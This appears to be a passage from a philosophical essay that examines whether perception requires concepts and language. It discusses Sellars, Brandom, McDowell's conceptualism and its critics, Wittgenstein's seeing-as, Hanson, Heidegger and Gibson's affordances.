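A thermometer responds reliably to heat, but nobody thinks it knows that the room is warm. The philosopher H. H. Price used the name "thermometer view" for the theory that a word like "green" has its meaning because speakers reliably say it in front of green things. Sellars, like Price, rejected the theory.

Sellars argues that for Anna's saying "This is green" to express knowledge, her statement must also have authority, in the sense that other people can infer from it that something green is there. A thermometer reading has this kind of authority too, but Anna must recognise the authority of her own statement. She has to know that, in normal light, her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign that something green is in front of her. So she needs the concepts of green, of reporting and of normal conditions, as well as some general knowledge about which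 things are signs of others. Sellars concludes that calling Anna's state knowledge places it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as a doctor might describe her blood pressure.

Brandom's parrot has only one of the two abilities that Sellars thinks an observer must combine. It responds reliably to red things, but it can't use its response as a reason for anything. Brandom compares two children who say "The house is on fire". Adults usually assume that a two-year-old doesn't know what the words mean, but they ask a five-year-old how she knows and what they should do. They treat her as having made a claim, because they expect her to understand what follows from it and what would count against it. Brandom also describes a physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, where particles leave visible trails, and reports a mu-meson without inferring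 it from the trail. Brandom counts this as seeing a mu-meson because of what the physicist's words imply, for example that the thing is far smaller than a finger.

Brandom concludes that no language could consist only of reports, since a report has meaning only if speakers can also reason with it. He also thinks a language of pure reasoning is impossible, because speakers must at least be able to respond to one another's words.

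Sellars seems to ask too much of ordinary observers. A three-year-old who calls a leaf green surely knows that it is green but has probably never thought about whether such statements are reliable. The requirement would be easier to meet if the child needed only practical skill, such as looking again when somebody mentions the lighting, but Sellars explicitly rejects this and says that the observer must know general facts. Brandom's version is more lenient, because it requires practical skill and that other people treat the child as responsible for the claim.

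The requirement also seems to lead to another regress. Anna can learn that her colour reports are reliable only from past observations, and these would have required knowledge of reliability too. Sellars replies that Anna must now know that she called green things green in the past, but she need not have known at the time that they were green. Similarly, someone can remember a noise in the night and find out only later that it was a fox. But that person was at least aware of a noise. According to psychological nominalism, Anna as a child was not aware of things as being any particular way, so it is unclear what she could remember as an adult. In 1971 lectures quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars relies instead on what a competent speaker knows about how people learn such words. This avoids the problem with memory but still demands as much of ordinary speakers.

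### How a child could learn a first word

If nobody is aware of anything as being some way before having language, it is hard to see how anyone starts to learn language. When a parent holds up a cup and says "cup", the child apparently has to notice the cup to learn the word.

Sellars replies that children begin by forming habits, without grasping what any word means. A child gradually learns to make the sound "green" in front of green things, while adults approve or correct. Sensations of green help to cause the sound, but the child need not be aware of them or of the colour. On Brandom's account, the child also learns to move from one sound to another, from "green" to "coloured" but not to "red". These moves start out as trained responses too. Once the child has enough of these habits, and they fit together well enough, we can rightly say that the child has the concept of green along with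 many others, so no particular word has to give the child its first concept.

This removes the circularity, because a child can acquire the habits behind the concepts one at a time, even though the child can have the concepts only as a group. But this may not fully describe what children do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can start learning the concept of a cow when another person points out cows, because both people can see them. But pointing helps only if the child looks at the cow and not at the finger or the field. Sellars has to treat this looking as a trained or natural response that picks out the cow without presenting it as anything. If the child also keeps track of the cow as it turns and walks away, Burge would say that the child already perceives it. Psychologists have tested what infants notice before they can talk, and their results bear on which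 description is correct.

Some of Sellars's followers describe the beginning of knowledge as a change of status. O'Shea quotes Richard Rorty, who compared a child's entry into language with an eighteenth birthday, when a person acquires new rights and responsibilities. Rorty says that what changes is the child's relations with other people, "not a shift inside the person". Brandom makes a similar comparison with signing a mortgage. Some seventeen-year-olds understand the commitment better than some twenty-two-year-olds, but only the older person's signature is binding. This is a plausible account of when people count as knowing something, but a much less plausible account of perception, because whether a child sees a cup depends on what happens in the child, not on how other people treat them.

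### Bees and maps

Sellars later allowed for awareness without language. *Mental events* (Sellars, 1981) calls the idea of an innate, pre-linguistic awareness of something as something "perfectly intelligible". It also applies the idea of representation to animals. An organism represents things, Sellars says, when its states belong to a system it uses to map its surroundings and locate itself and its behaviour on the map. Natural selection can produce such a system, as it has in bees, and humans probably have a simple one from birth.

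A map can represent a thing as having a feature without using a separate word for the feature. Slides by O'Shea illustrate this with a notation called Jumblese, in which the style of a name describes the thing named. Italics mean the thing is red and a capital letter means it is triangular, so a single italic capital represents a particular thing as a red triangle.

Sellars still thought that humans can make a kind of inference that other animals can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he credited animals with inferences such as "Smoke here, so fire nearby", which he called Humean. Inferences that he called Aristotelian also include the general rule that wherever there is smoke there is fire. This requires symbols for "all" and "if", which Sellars thought animals lack.

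O'Shea sees the later view as a development of psychological nominalism. He argues that Sellars's basic idea was that a state is awareness of something only as part of a larger system with standards of correct functioning. Social rules provide the standards for speakers, and evolution provides them for bees, whose map-making systems have a biological job that they can do well or badly. On this reading, Sellars still rejected isolated, self-explanatory awareness and gave up only the requirement that the system be a language. Burge's objection to other theories based on biological function also applies here, because a state that serves an animal well may still be inaccurate.

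Whether or not O'Shea is right about the continuity, the change undermines the argument that only language users perceive. If a bee can be aware of something as something, then taking something to be some way does not require language. Sellars could say that a bee has no concepts, in which case premise 2 is false, or count its representations as simple concepts, in which case premise 3 is false.

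### Knowing and perceiving

The later view leaves Sellars's attack on the Given largely intact. A bee can represent a flower without being able to justify anything, so its awareness can't be the foundation of knowledge that empiricists were looking for. This suggests that the 1956 argument is stronger as a claim about knowledge than as a claim about perception. Its main steps concern what makes a belief justified and what a speaker must know to make an authoritative report, so someone can accept all of them and still think that a one-year-old sees the cup.

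Sellars may have overlooked this possibility in 1956 because he worked with only two kinds of state: sensations, which have causes but don't represent anything as being some way, and thoughts, which do represent things as being some way and have a place in reasoning. The perceptual states that Burge describes fall in between, since they can be accurate or inaccurate but play no part in general reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sellars rejected candidates for the Given one by one, without proving that his list was complete. Burge's states also don't have to be a foundation for knowledge to count as perception.

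Philosophers dispute how much Sellars meant to say about perception. Brandom takes him to be explaining observation reports as reliable responses that are also claims, with no essential role for conscious experience. The stock example is the chicken-sexer of philosophical folklore, who correctly sorts chicks by sex without any experience that reveals the difference. If observation can be like that, we can't learn what experience requires from a theory of observational knowledge. In *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, McDowell says he thinks Brandom has misread the essay. He points to the passages where Sellars says that experiences themselves contain claims, and that a person who says "It looks green" is reporting such an experience.

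The text supports McDowell's reading here, since Sellars calls "looks" statements reports and promises to explain how an experience can contain a claim. On this reading, experience still supports knowledge, as empiricists thought, but only in someone who already knows other things. Concepts are also part of the experience itself, not just of what people say about it. But Sellars mostly describes what an adult's experience is like, and his essay doesn't show that experience must contain such claims. McDowell later tried to argue that it must, based on what an experience has to be like to give someone a reason for a belief.

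## McDowell: the argument that perception must be conceptual to give reasons

John McDowell, a South African-born philosopher who taught at Oxford and then at Pittsburgh, accepts Sellars's attack on the Given, and so agrees that bare sensations can't justify beliefs. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argues that experience can justify them, but only because it already involves concepts. If he is right, premise 2 holds at least for perceivers who have reasons for their beliefs, whatever we think of Kant's categories or of Sellars's account of how children learn words.

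### Two ways to lose the world

Suppose Anna looks at a cup and comes to believe that it is red. Donald Davidson held that events in her eyes and brain cause this belief but don't give her a reason for it. Like Sellars, he thought that a sensation can't support a belief because sensations aren't true or false. In his view, nothing can be a reason for a belief "except another belief". This is a coherentist theory of justification, on which beliefs are justified by how they fit together with other beliefs.

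A fairy tale can be coherent too, so coherence alone doesn't seem to connect beliefs with the world. Davidson answered that a person believes what an ideal interpreter would take them to believe, and that an interpreter can make sense of people only by finding most of their beliefs true. McDowell objects by imagining a brain in a vat that gets from a computer the same signals Anna's brain gets from her eyes. Davidson's interpreter would say that most of the brain's beliefs are true, because they are about the computer's electronic states. This doesn't reassure McDowell, because if the same experience could be of a cup or of electronic states, Anna seems to know her own beliefs much less well than she thought. He compares thought, on Davidson's theory, to a wheel spinning without friction.

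In *Spin Control*, Byrne (1996) thinks Davidson can answer this objection, which assumes that things seem the same to Anna and to the brain. Davidson could hold that how things seem to someone depends on what their mental states are about, so that things seem quite different to the brain. Or he could deny that anyone can interpret the brain at all, and add that things don't seem any way to it if it has no beliefs.

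The other option is to go back to the Given and base beliefs on something the senses supply from outside thought. McDowell objects that this would give Anna an excuse for her belief when she needs a justification. If a tornado drops a woman in a town that has banished her, nobody can blame her for being there, but she still has no right to be. Similarly, if the world merely forces a belief on Anna, she isn't to blame for it, but she has no reason to think it true.

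McDowell thinks philosophers swing back and forth between these positions because of a worry that goes deeper than knowledge. He explained it in a 1999 lecture, which Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*. A thought is about the cup only if the way the cup is makes the thought correct or incorrect. This naturally suggests that the impressions the world makes on us must be able to count for or against our thoughts, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine called experience a "tribunal". Yet impressions are events in nature. Quine himself described them as the stimulation of nerve endings, which seems unable to count for or against a thought. Together these two ideas imply that nobody can think about the world. Davidson rejects the first idea, that impressions must count for or against thoughts. McDowell rejects the second and holds that an event in nature can be a reason. He prefers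 his own solution because he can explain why the idea he rejects is tempting, while Davidson doesn't explain why his is.

Byrne doubts that there is a problem to solve. He says it would be puzzling if people could think about dogs although no dog had ever affected anyone's senses, but dogs do cause our beliefs about dogs, and he sees no mystery beyond that. He asks what would be so bad if perception gave us no reasons, only reliable causal connections, which he calls "schmeasons". McDowell could reply that a thermometer's readings have reliable causes too, and a thermometer has no thoughts about heat. This is a good reason to think that thought requires more than reliable causes, but not that it requires justification. It might instead require the kind of accuracy that Burge finds in perceptual constancies.

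### Concepts at work in experience

McDowell's solution is a short argument:

1. Experience gives people reasons for their beliefs about the world.
2. Only something with conceptual content can be a reason for a belief.
3. So experience has conceptual content, which means that concepts are already at work in it before anyone makes a judgement.

Davidson would deny the first step, and a believer in the Given would deny the second. McDowell agrees with Davidson that reasons can't come from outside thought, but he thinks Davidson was wrong to conclude that only beliefs can be reasons.

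When Anna judges that there is a red cup in front of her, she combines her concepts of red and cup, somewhat as a speaker combines words in a sentence, a comparison McDowell takes from the philosopher Peter Geach. According to McDowell, the same abilities are at work, in the same combination, when she simply sees the red cup. But she decides what to judge and is responsible for the result, whereas she has no choice about how the cup looks. McDowell therefore says that she exercises her concepts in judging, while in experience the world "actualizes" them.

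Learned abilities can work involuntarily, which makes it less odd that an ability for free and responsible thinking could operate without the perceiver doing anything. In the discussion after the lecture, Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter gave the example of a film hero who has practised martial arts for so long that the mere presence of a villain sets off his moves. He learned them for deliberate use, but now they also happen without a decision. A more familiar example is that literate people can't look at the word STOP on a road sign and see only shapes. These examples don't show that seeing a cup draws on an ability of this kind. McDowell relies on his argument about reasons to show that.

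He also thinks that experience, when nothing goes wrong, makes facts themselves available to us. Anna takes in that the cup is red, which is both something she can judge and how the cup is. McDowell contrasts this with the old picture of the mind as a wax tablet in which objects leave dents. An expert might work out from a dent's shape what made it, but the dent isn't a reason for anything.

Brandom is puzzled by the role of experience here. Events in Anna's nervous system cause her to report that the cup is red, and the fact that it is red makes her report correct. He asks why there should also be an inner experience that does both. McDowell replies that the fact can guide Anna's judgement only if it is available to her, and that having the experience is having the fact available. He blames the puzzle on the assumption that an experience is something inside a person, standing between them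 and the world.

Several critics have accused McDowell of idealism because he claims that we see facts, and that facts have the same form as thoughts. Tomaszewska's *Experience and Conceptual Content in Kant and McDowell* (2011) quotes Michael Friedman, who can't see why the view isn't "finally a version of Coherentism". If beliefs answer only to other things with the form of thoughts, the world again seems not to constrain them. Tomaszewska also quotes a defence by Crispin Wright, who says that for McDowell facts are conceptual only in the sense that someone could conceive them. A cup can weigh 300 grams although nobody has ever thought about its weight. Wright's point rules out the idea that minds make the facts, but Friedman can still ask what the cup contributes to Anna's experience. McDowell can't just say that she has no control over the experience, because that is true of hallucinations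 too. He says instead that when she really sees the cup, the cup itself is part of what she experiences, and that a hallucination only seems to be like this.

Tomaszewska's own objection is that McDowell gives the senses too small a role. He denies that they make even a notionally separate contribution to knowledge, whereas Kant thought they did. Kant pointed out that a hand and its mirror image match in size and in the arrangement of their parts, yet one can't fill the space of the other. He took such cases to show that some of our knowledge of space doesn't come from concepts.

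### Lines that go on looking unequal

McDowell uses the Müller-Lyer lines to show that experience is not a kind of belief, even if the two can have the same content. The lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. As Kalpokas (2019) explains in *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience*, McDowell's point is that experience presents the lines as unequal but leaves the viewer free to accept or reject that appearance.

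The Müller-Lyer illusion is also a problem for McDowell because it persists after the viewer learns that the lines are equal. He holds that the concepts at work in experience must belong to a network of ideas that thinkers keep adjusting for good reasons, but the look of the lines doesn't adjust. We would expect this if vision had its own way of representing length, separate from the concept *longer*. Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer* describes how the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the illusion as his central example in arguing that parts of the visual system are modules, which keep producing the same result whatever the person knows.

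McDowell can answer that the viewer does adjust, because she stops trusting how the lines look and can say exactly what is wrong with their appearance. But a nonconceptualist would agree that a viewer who has the concept *longer* can apply it to the appearance. So the illusion is good evidence that experience differs from considered judgement, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether experience involves concepts.

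Byrne later went further than McDowell. In "Concepts, Belief, and Perception" (2020), he argued that all perception, even in lizards and bees, involves belief and therefore concepts, in one reasonable sense of the word. On this view, the viewer who has measured the lines holds two conflicting beliefs. People can usually give up one of two conflicting beliefs when they notice the conflict, but here nobody can. If Byrne is right anyway, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 must be false in the same sense of "concept", since lizards and bees have no language.

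### Can an experience without concepts be a reason?

The most important objections to McDowell concern his claim that only something conceptual can be a reason. The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that an experience can present a tile as square to someone who lacks the concept of a square, and can still justify a belief. He argues that it can do so because, if the person's senses are working properly, it occurs only when something square is there.

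McDowell replies that this may explain why the belief is likely to be true, but doesn't identify the person's own reason for holding it. He thinks a person's reasons must be ones she could give if asked. Someone who had studied Peacocke's theory could argue from the nature of her experience to the shape of the tile, but most people have never heard of the theory.

Byrne accepts, for the sake of argument, that people must be able to state their reasons. Anna can do so without any theory. If someone asks why she thinks the tile is square, she can say, "Because it looks square." She needs the concept of a square to say this, but she already needed it to judge that the tile was square. It doesn't follow that she needed it to have the experience. A child without the concept might see the tile in just the same way. The child couldn't treat the experience as a reason to think the tile is square,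 but only because the child couldn't yet think that the tile is square.

McDowell also argues that the content of Anna's experience must be conceptual because she can go on to judge the very thing she experiences. Byrne points out that two states can share a content even if only one of them requires the person to have the corresponding concepts. This objection depends on the distinction Riki Heck drew in 2000 between the concepts a state requires and the kind of content it has. Heck, too, thought that nonconceptual experiences could justify beliefs, because they already present the world as being some way and because people can refer to how things look when they give their reasons.

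Bill Brewer offered a stronger defence of conceptualism in *Perception and Reason* (1999). Pereira Gandarillas (2016) reports in *Las nuevas intuiciones conceptuales de John McDowell* that Brewer requires a thinker to be able to recognise a reason as a reason. For example, a rash may be excellent evidence that a patient has measles, but it isn't the patient's reason for thinking so unless the patient knows what the rash means. Brewer also holds that a state can provide reasons only through its links with propositions that can figure in an inference. If an experience had no conceptual content, a theorist might see how it supported a belief, but it would not be the perceiver's own reason for holding that belief.

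The comparison with a rash is less damaging than it looks, because a rash doesn't present anything as being so. On Peacocke's view, Anna's experience does present the tile as square, so she doesn't have to learn what the experience is a sign of. Brewer's requirement may also be too strict, as Sellars's was for the three-year-old who calls a leaf green. The child surely has a reason for calling it green, though she may not yet have the concept of a reason. If recognising a reason were a further judgement, that judgement would need a reason too, and so on without end. Brewer can avoid this regress by making the recognition part of the experience itself, but that assumes much of what he set out to show.

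McDowell might still insist that, on Byrne's account, Anna's reason is her belief that the tile looks square, which would make the experience only a cause, as it was for Davidson. But a statement of a reason isn't usually the reason itself. When a driver explains that she braked because a child ran into the road, her reason was the child, not her sentence about the child. Byrne can likewise say that Anna's reason is her experience, not her statement about it. So the argument from reasons gives good grounds for thinking that a person needs concepts to have reasons, but much weaker grounds for thinking that those concepts shape the experience that supplies the reasons.

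### Travis: does experience represent anything?

McDowell, Peacocke and Brewer all assumed that experience presents things as being some way. Charles Travis rejects the assumption in "The Silence of the Senses" (2004). Anna's cup looks just like a china cup, but it also looks just like a good plastic copy and just like the front half of a cup. For her experience to be accurate or inaccurate, it would have to present the thing as being one particular way, and the look of the cup doesn't single one out. Travis concludes that if Anna takes a plastic cup for china, the mistake lies entirely in her judgement. He treats illusions the same way. The Müller-Lyer lines really look the way unequal lines often look, and a viewer goes wrong only by concluding that they are unequal.

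The argument works better for kinds of thing, such as china cups, than for simple visible features. A red cup in daylight looks more like a red cup than a green one, and the Müller-Lyer lines look more like unequal lines than equal ones. In such cases there does seem to be a particular way the scene looks, which can differ from the way it is.

Travis can also explain how seeing the cup gives Anna a reason, since the cup is there in view and she recognises it as red. On his account she needs concepts to recognise it, but not to see it. In 1994 McDowell would have classed this as a version of the Given, because what Anna sees would be conceptual only after she had recognised it. Brewer, however, changed sides, and by 2006 he was objecting that theories which attribute content to experience replace "direct openness to the elements of physical reality" with an act of classification.

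### The revision of 2008

McDowell also changed his mind, though not as much. In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), he withdrew two claims he had made in *Mind and World*. One was that experience has propositional content, the kind a whole sentence expresses, such as "the cup is red". The other was that the content of an experience includes everything the experience enables someone to know without inference.

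McDowell gives the example of seeing a cardinal, a North American songbird. He knows at once that it is a cardinal, but somebody next to him who has never heard of cardinals could see the bird in the same way. He concludes that the concept of a cardinal isn't part of his experience, and that he applies it to something he sees anyway. The experience still involves concepts of colour, which only sight detects, and of features such as shape, size, position and movement, which other senses can detect too. It also presents these features as belonging to one thing. McDowell suggests that the concept of an animal may describe this unity, roughly as Kant's categories describe the unity of an object.

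He calls what is left "intuitional content", after Kant's intuitions. On this view, Anna's experience is closer to "this red cup" than to "this cup is red". A speaker makes a statement by putting meanings together one by one, but nobody puts an experience together that way. To say that the cup is red, Anna first has to pick out its colour from the rest of what she sees. McDowell holds that she could do this for any aspect of the experience, even one she has no word for yet. He keeps his earlier suggestion that "that shade" can express a concept for a colour without a name, but no longer requires Anna to have such a concept for every colour she sees.

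With the new view, McDowell responds to both Davidson and Travis. Davidson had argued that if experience has the content of a belief, there is little reason not to call it a belief. McDowell now agrees that if experiences had propositional content, having one would be hard to distinguish from "taking things to be so". He also accepts Travis's point that experience simply brings our surroundings into view, but adds that it can give us reasons by doing so only if our conceptual abilities are at work. The change also removes any suggestion that perceivers infer their beliefs from their experiences. According to Pereira Gandarillas, McDowell admitted that readers could find this inferential model in *Mind and World*.

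It is doubtful that the new view still supports premise 2. Pereira Gandarillas argues that it is conceptualist only in a weaker sense and leaves room for some nonconceptual elements in experience. In 1994 McDowell held that concepts had to make up everything an experience presented, but in 2008 he required only that the perceiver could form a concept for any part of it. Kalpokas cites Tim Crane's observation that many nonconceptualists could accept this, since they also think that people can form concepts for what they already see.

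McDowell's remaining disagreement with them is about the unity of experience. He follows Kant's claim that the same function unifies an intuition and a judgement. But as Kalpokas notes, the function that unifies a judgement joins a subject to a predicate. If that function also unifies experience, experience ought to have propositional content after all. If a different function unifies experience, McDowell needs another reason to call that function conceptual, and Burge's constancies are a rival explanation of how a perceiver sees one thing with several features.

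Kalpokas prefers the 1994 view and supports it with the case of two people who hear a speech in a language that only one of them understands. The speech sounds different to them, and concepts of pitch and loudness don't seem to explain the difference, so Kalpokas thinks that richer concepts must be part of what the person who understands the speech hears. Other philosophers say that this person hears the sounds differently but doesn't hear their meanings. Even if Kalpokas is right, the example shows only that concepts can be part of some experiences, not that every experience requires them.

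The revision also weakens the argument from reasons. Kalpokas objects that if Anna's experience isn't propositional, it can't support her belief directly. She would have to rely on the further thought that she is seeing a red cup, and that thought would then be her reason. McDowell wrote in 2013 that he doesn't think reasons have to be propositional, but Kalpokas complains that he gives no clue how they could be anything else. Peacocke and Heck can also object that if an experience can be a reason without having the form of a judgement, it is much less obvious that it must have conceptual content to be one.

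Some critics add that the revision brings back the Given. McDowell anticipated this. He wrote that there is nothing wrong with saying that the senses give us things to know, and that the myth is that they could do so for someone without the abilities needed to receive them. But intuitional content seems to be the same for everyone, whether or not they know about cardinals, and to be the basis for what they learn later. So it looks like a fixed layer that supports all other knowledge without depending on it, which is close to what Sellars attacked. Kant could treat his categories as fixed because they are purely formal. But "red" and "animal" are concepts of particular features and kinds of thing, and McDowell had held that thinkers must be ready to revise such concepts. He could say that these concepts are innate, but then he would have to explain how a person's view of the cardinal differs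 from a cat's.

McDowell offers a partial defence in his 1999 lecture, which replies to Michael Williams's charge that he is a foundationalist. He said that experiences support our beliefs but also depend on them, because nobody can have one concept without many others. The same could be true of intuitional content, since a person might need a whole system of concepts before seeing anything as red, even if learning about cardinals makes no further difference. This distinguishes the view from Sellars's Given, but it doesn't explain how experience could lead someone to revise the concepts that are always at work in it.

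### Learning a language

The argument from reasons doesn't mention language. McDowell brings language in to explain how concepts can be involved in the senses of a natural creature. He says that people acquire a second nature through upbringing, a set of habits and abilities that become as natural to them as walking. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, quotes McDowell's statement that human beings "are born mere animals" and become thinkers, chiefly by learning a language. On views of this kind, children at first use words correctly without having reasons for doing so, and gradually come to be guided by a grasp of reasons. McDowell regards a language as a store of earlier generations' conclusions about what counts as a reason for what. A child who learns to talk about smoke and fire also learns that smoke is a reason to look for a fire.

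Sellars had described the space of reasons as that of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". In the 1999 lecture, McDowell takes this to imply that a person comes to have conceptual abilities, in the sense relevant to his argument, by learning a language. That would give him premise 3. But this step rests on Sellars's description, and McDowell remarks in the same lecture that people don't always express their judgements in language. Even if his account of upbringing is accurate, it describes how human beings come to have concepts and leaves open whether other creatures could get them in another way.

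McDowell could make premise 3 true by definition, by counting as concepts only the abilities of someone who can give and ask for reasons in words. Then premise 2 would mean that nobody can take a cup to be red without being able to defend that claim, which is much more than his argument from reasons establishes. He doesn't accept that conclusion, since he grants that dogs see things. But he does think language transforms what perceiving is for those who have it, an idea he connects with the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, for whom having a language and having a world go together.

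## Seeing something as something: Wittgenstein, Heidegger and Gadamer

According to Premise 1, to perceive the world is to take something as being some way. Sellars and McDowell relied on a similar idea but concentrated on the concepts they thought it required. The word "as" needs attention too, because someone might see a cup as graspable, or as standing out from the table, without having a concept for either. Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, examined the word in Part II of *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953.

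### The duck-rabbit

Wittgenstein's best-known example is a drawing that can look like a duck's head or a rabbit's. Two long shapes at one side are either the duck's bill or the rabbit's ears, so the two animals face in opposite directions. The drawing first appeared in a German weekly in 1892, according to Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit* (2021). Wittgenstein took it from the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, who had found a version in *Harper's Magazine*.

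Someone who has seen only the rabbit in the duck-rabbit drawing may suddenly see the duck. Wittgenstein calls this the dawning of an aspect. She knows the lines haven't moved, yet she describes the change as if the drawing had altered. If she copies what she sees before and after, she produces the same drawing twice, so the shapes and colours she sees have not changed.

When a viewer who saw the drawing as a duck comes to see it as a rabbit, Wittgenstein thinks it is misleading to say that her inner picture has changed. We model the inner picture on ordinary ones, and an ordinary picture that reproduced her shapes and colours exactly would show no change. He is also inclined to reject the idea that she sees the same thing throughout and only interprets it differently. Interpreting is something people do, and it involves hypotheses that may prove false, whereas a viewer who sees a duck in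 the drawing isn't guessing. But seeing an aspect, such as the duck or the rabbit, also differs from seeing a colour, because she can try to see the figure as a rabbit when asked, while nobody can obey an order to see a leaf as green. The dawning of an aspect therefore seems to him "half visual experience, half thought".

The drawing reflects the same light whether the viewer sees one animal or the other, so what people see doesn't depend only on the light that reaches their eyes. Someone might conclude from this that all seeing is seeing-as, and that ambiguous drawings only make this obvious.

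Wittgenstein rejected that conclusion. He says it would make no sense for someone who sees a knife and fork to say "Now I am seeing this as a knife and fork". People don't "take" the cutlery at a meal for cutlery, any more than they try to move their mouths when they eat. A viewer who has never noticed the duck would simply say that the drawing shows a rabbit. Somebody who knows that the drawing is ambiguous can say that this viewer is seeing it as a rabbit, but the viewer can't say this of herself.

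In a 1961 paper, the British philosopher Paul Grice suspected that remarks like the one about cutlery confuse what is odd to say with what is false. If a diner said she saw her fork as a fork, we would wonder what else she thought it might be, but she could still be telling the truth. Given Grice's point, Wittgenstein's remark doesn't refute premise 1. The duck-rabbit doesn't prove the premise, though, because a drawing with two aspects can't show that people also take things as something when only one aspect is available.

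The possibility of error supports the premise better. A diner who reaches for a fork in poor light may find that she has picked up a spoon. She was wrong, though she did nothing that felt like taking the spoon for a fork. If taking-as means only being in a state that can be right or wrong in this way, it doesn't have to be an act, and Wittgenstein's comparison with trying to move one's mouth no longer counts against the premise.

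### What it takes to see an aspect

Seeing some of the aspects Wittgenstein describes takes much more than seeing others. His double cross can be seen as a white cross on a black ground or a black cross on a white ground. A viewer can report the change just by pointing to a separate white cross and then to a black one, and Wittgenstein says we could imagine a child doing this before it could talk. Only people who know what ducks and rabbits look like can see the two heads in the duck-rabbit. Seeing a bare triangle as an object that has fallen over takes imagination. A pupil who has only just met the word "apex" can't yet see one corner of a triangle as the apex and then another, because this takes some skill in using such figures. Wittgenstein writes that "the substratum of this experience is the mastery of a technique".

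Premise 2 fits the triangle's apex much better than it fits the double cross. A conceptualist could say that the child who points already has the concept of a cross. But if pointing is enough to show this, a child without language can have a concept, and premise 3 is false. If pointing isn't enough, the child sees the figure as a white cross without having the concept, and premise 2 is false. Wittgenstein only imagined this child, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't settle it.

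He also imagined a person who can't see something as something, and called this aspect-blindness. An aspect-blind man could pick out the figures that contain a black cross, but he would never exclaim that the double cross had just turned into one. He could recognise a line drawing as a representation of a cube, but the drawing would never jump from one aspect to the other for him. Pictures would mean something quite different to him, and he might read a painting as we read a blueprint. Wittgenstein compared the condition to lacking a musical ear, and connected it with the way a word can seem to carry its meaning, then become a mere sound when we repeat it ten times.

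*Aspect-Blindness and Language* argues that no human being could be aspect-blind, although people do get used to the aspects of things and overlook them. The imagined aspect-blind man has concepts and applies them correctly to things in front of him, so applying a concept to something one sees isn't enough for the experience of seeing an aspect. Yet nothing suggests that he can't see his fork. Perceiving must therefore be possible without that experience, and premise 1 is plausible only if its "as" means something more ordinary.

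### Kepler and Tycho at sunrise

Norwood Russell Hanson, an American philosopher of science, used the duck-rabbit to reach the general conclusion that Wittgenstein had resisted. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe standing on a hill at dawn. Tycho thinks the sun moves round a fixed earth, while Kepler thinks the earth moves. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing in the east.

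Hanson accepts that the same light reaches Tycho's and Kepler's eyes and that both could report a bright disc between patches of green and blue. But he denies that they first see the disc and then add their theories to it. He thinks Tycho sees the sun rising, and Kepler sees the horizon dropping away from a stationary sun. Hanson concludes that seeing is "theory-laden", meaning that what people know or believe shapes what they see. He adds that seeing is something people do, and that eyeballs and cameras are blind.

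Tycho and Kepler see the same object and believe different things about it. Hanson also needs the dawn to look different to them, and his example doesn't show that it does. The viewer of the duck-rabbit notices a change in how the figure looks, but most people now agree with Kepler and the sun still seems to climb, much as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. With some effort we may be able to see the horizon tipping downwards, but a person who fails at this still sees the sunrise. If each astronomer did see the dawn as his own theory describes it, it would also be hard to explain how either could learn from it that he was wrong.

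Experiments can help settle whether knowledge can change how things look. But Hanson's example concerns a theory that people learn late, if at all. Even if he is right about the astronomers, a baby watching the same dawn might see the sun without seeing it as rising or as standing still.

### The wagon and the hammer

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that we take things as something in everyday life, without applying a theory. In *Being and Time* (1927), he says that we first hear a creaking wagon or a motorcycle, and that hearing a pure noise takes an artificial attitude. Even when people speak a language we don't know, we hear words we can't understand rather than a string of tones.

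Heidegger's claim is about what listeners are aware of, so it doesn't conflict with the fact that the ear responds to vibrations first. It is harder to apply to a sound in the night that nobody can identify, but the listener still hears the sound as coming from the kitchen, perhaps, or as a scrape rather than a thud. Wittgenstein describes a similar case, in which one person says an animal had long ears and another, who didn't recognise it, reports two long appendages. Both saw the animal as being some way. These examples fit premise 1, and they suggest that a perceiver can do without any particular concept, such as *ear* or *motorcycle*.

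Heidegger's main example is a tool. A carpenter understands a hammer as something for driving nails, and she shows this by hammering, whether or not she ever describes it. Heidegger calls this the as-structure of understanding, and by "interpretation" he means making it explicit. This can happen without words, as when the carpenter finds the hammer too heavy and just picks up another. Saying "The hammer is heavy" is a further step, which can lead her to see the hammer as an object with a certain weight rather than as a tool in her work.

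The example gives good reason to think people can take something as something without stating or judging anything, but it doesn't show that they can do so without concepts. Heidegger thinks that a hammer makes sense only in relation to nails, boards, houses and the people who will live in them, and someone who understands all this probably has the concept of a hammer. He also says that every interpretation starts from some prior conception of its object. He treats discourse, by which he means the articulation of what we understand, as being as basic as understanding.

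### Meaning without classification

Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher, thought that no layer of experience is free of meaning. "Because we are in the world, we are condemned to meaning", he wrote in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). He was not referring to the meanings of words. One of his simplest examples is a white patch on a plain background. The edge seems to belong to the patch, and the background seems to continue behind it. Seeing this already involves more than registering an array of light, as does seeing Wittgenstein's white cross on a black ground, but it is not obvious that it takes a concept.

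The American psychologist James Gibson developed a theory of perception that leaves concepts out. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that animals perceive affordances, the possibilities for action that things offer them. A firm, level surface at about knee height affords sitting. Because knee height varies, the same surface may afford sitting to an adult but not to a toddler. Gibson thought that light carries enough information for animals to pick up affordances directly, without inference, and that they need not classify the thing. A stone might serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and we can see what we could do with it without deciding which of these it is.

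Seeing an affordance seems to involve taking something to be a certain way, because it can be mistaken. Gibson himself discusses people who walk into a glass door because they see an open passage. The one-year-old who reaches for the cup with her fingers spread also treats it as something to grasp, but it may turn out to be only a picture.

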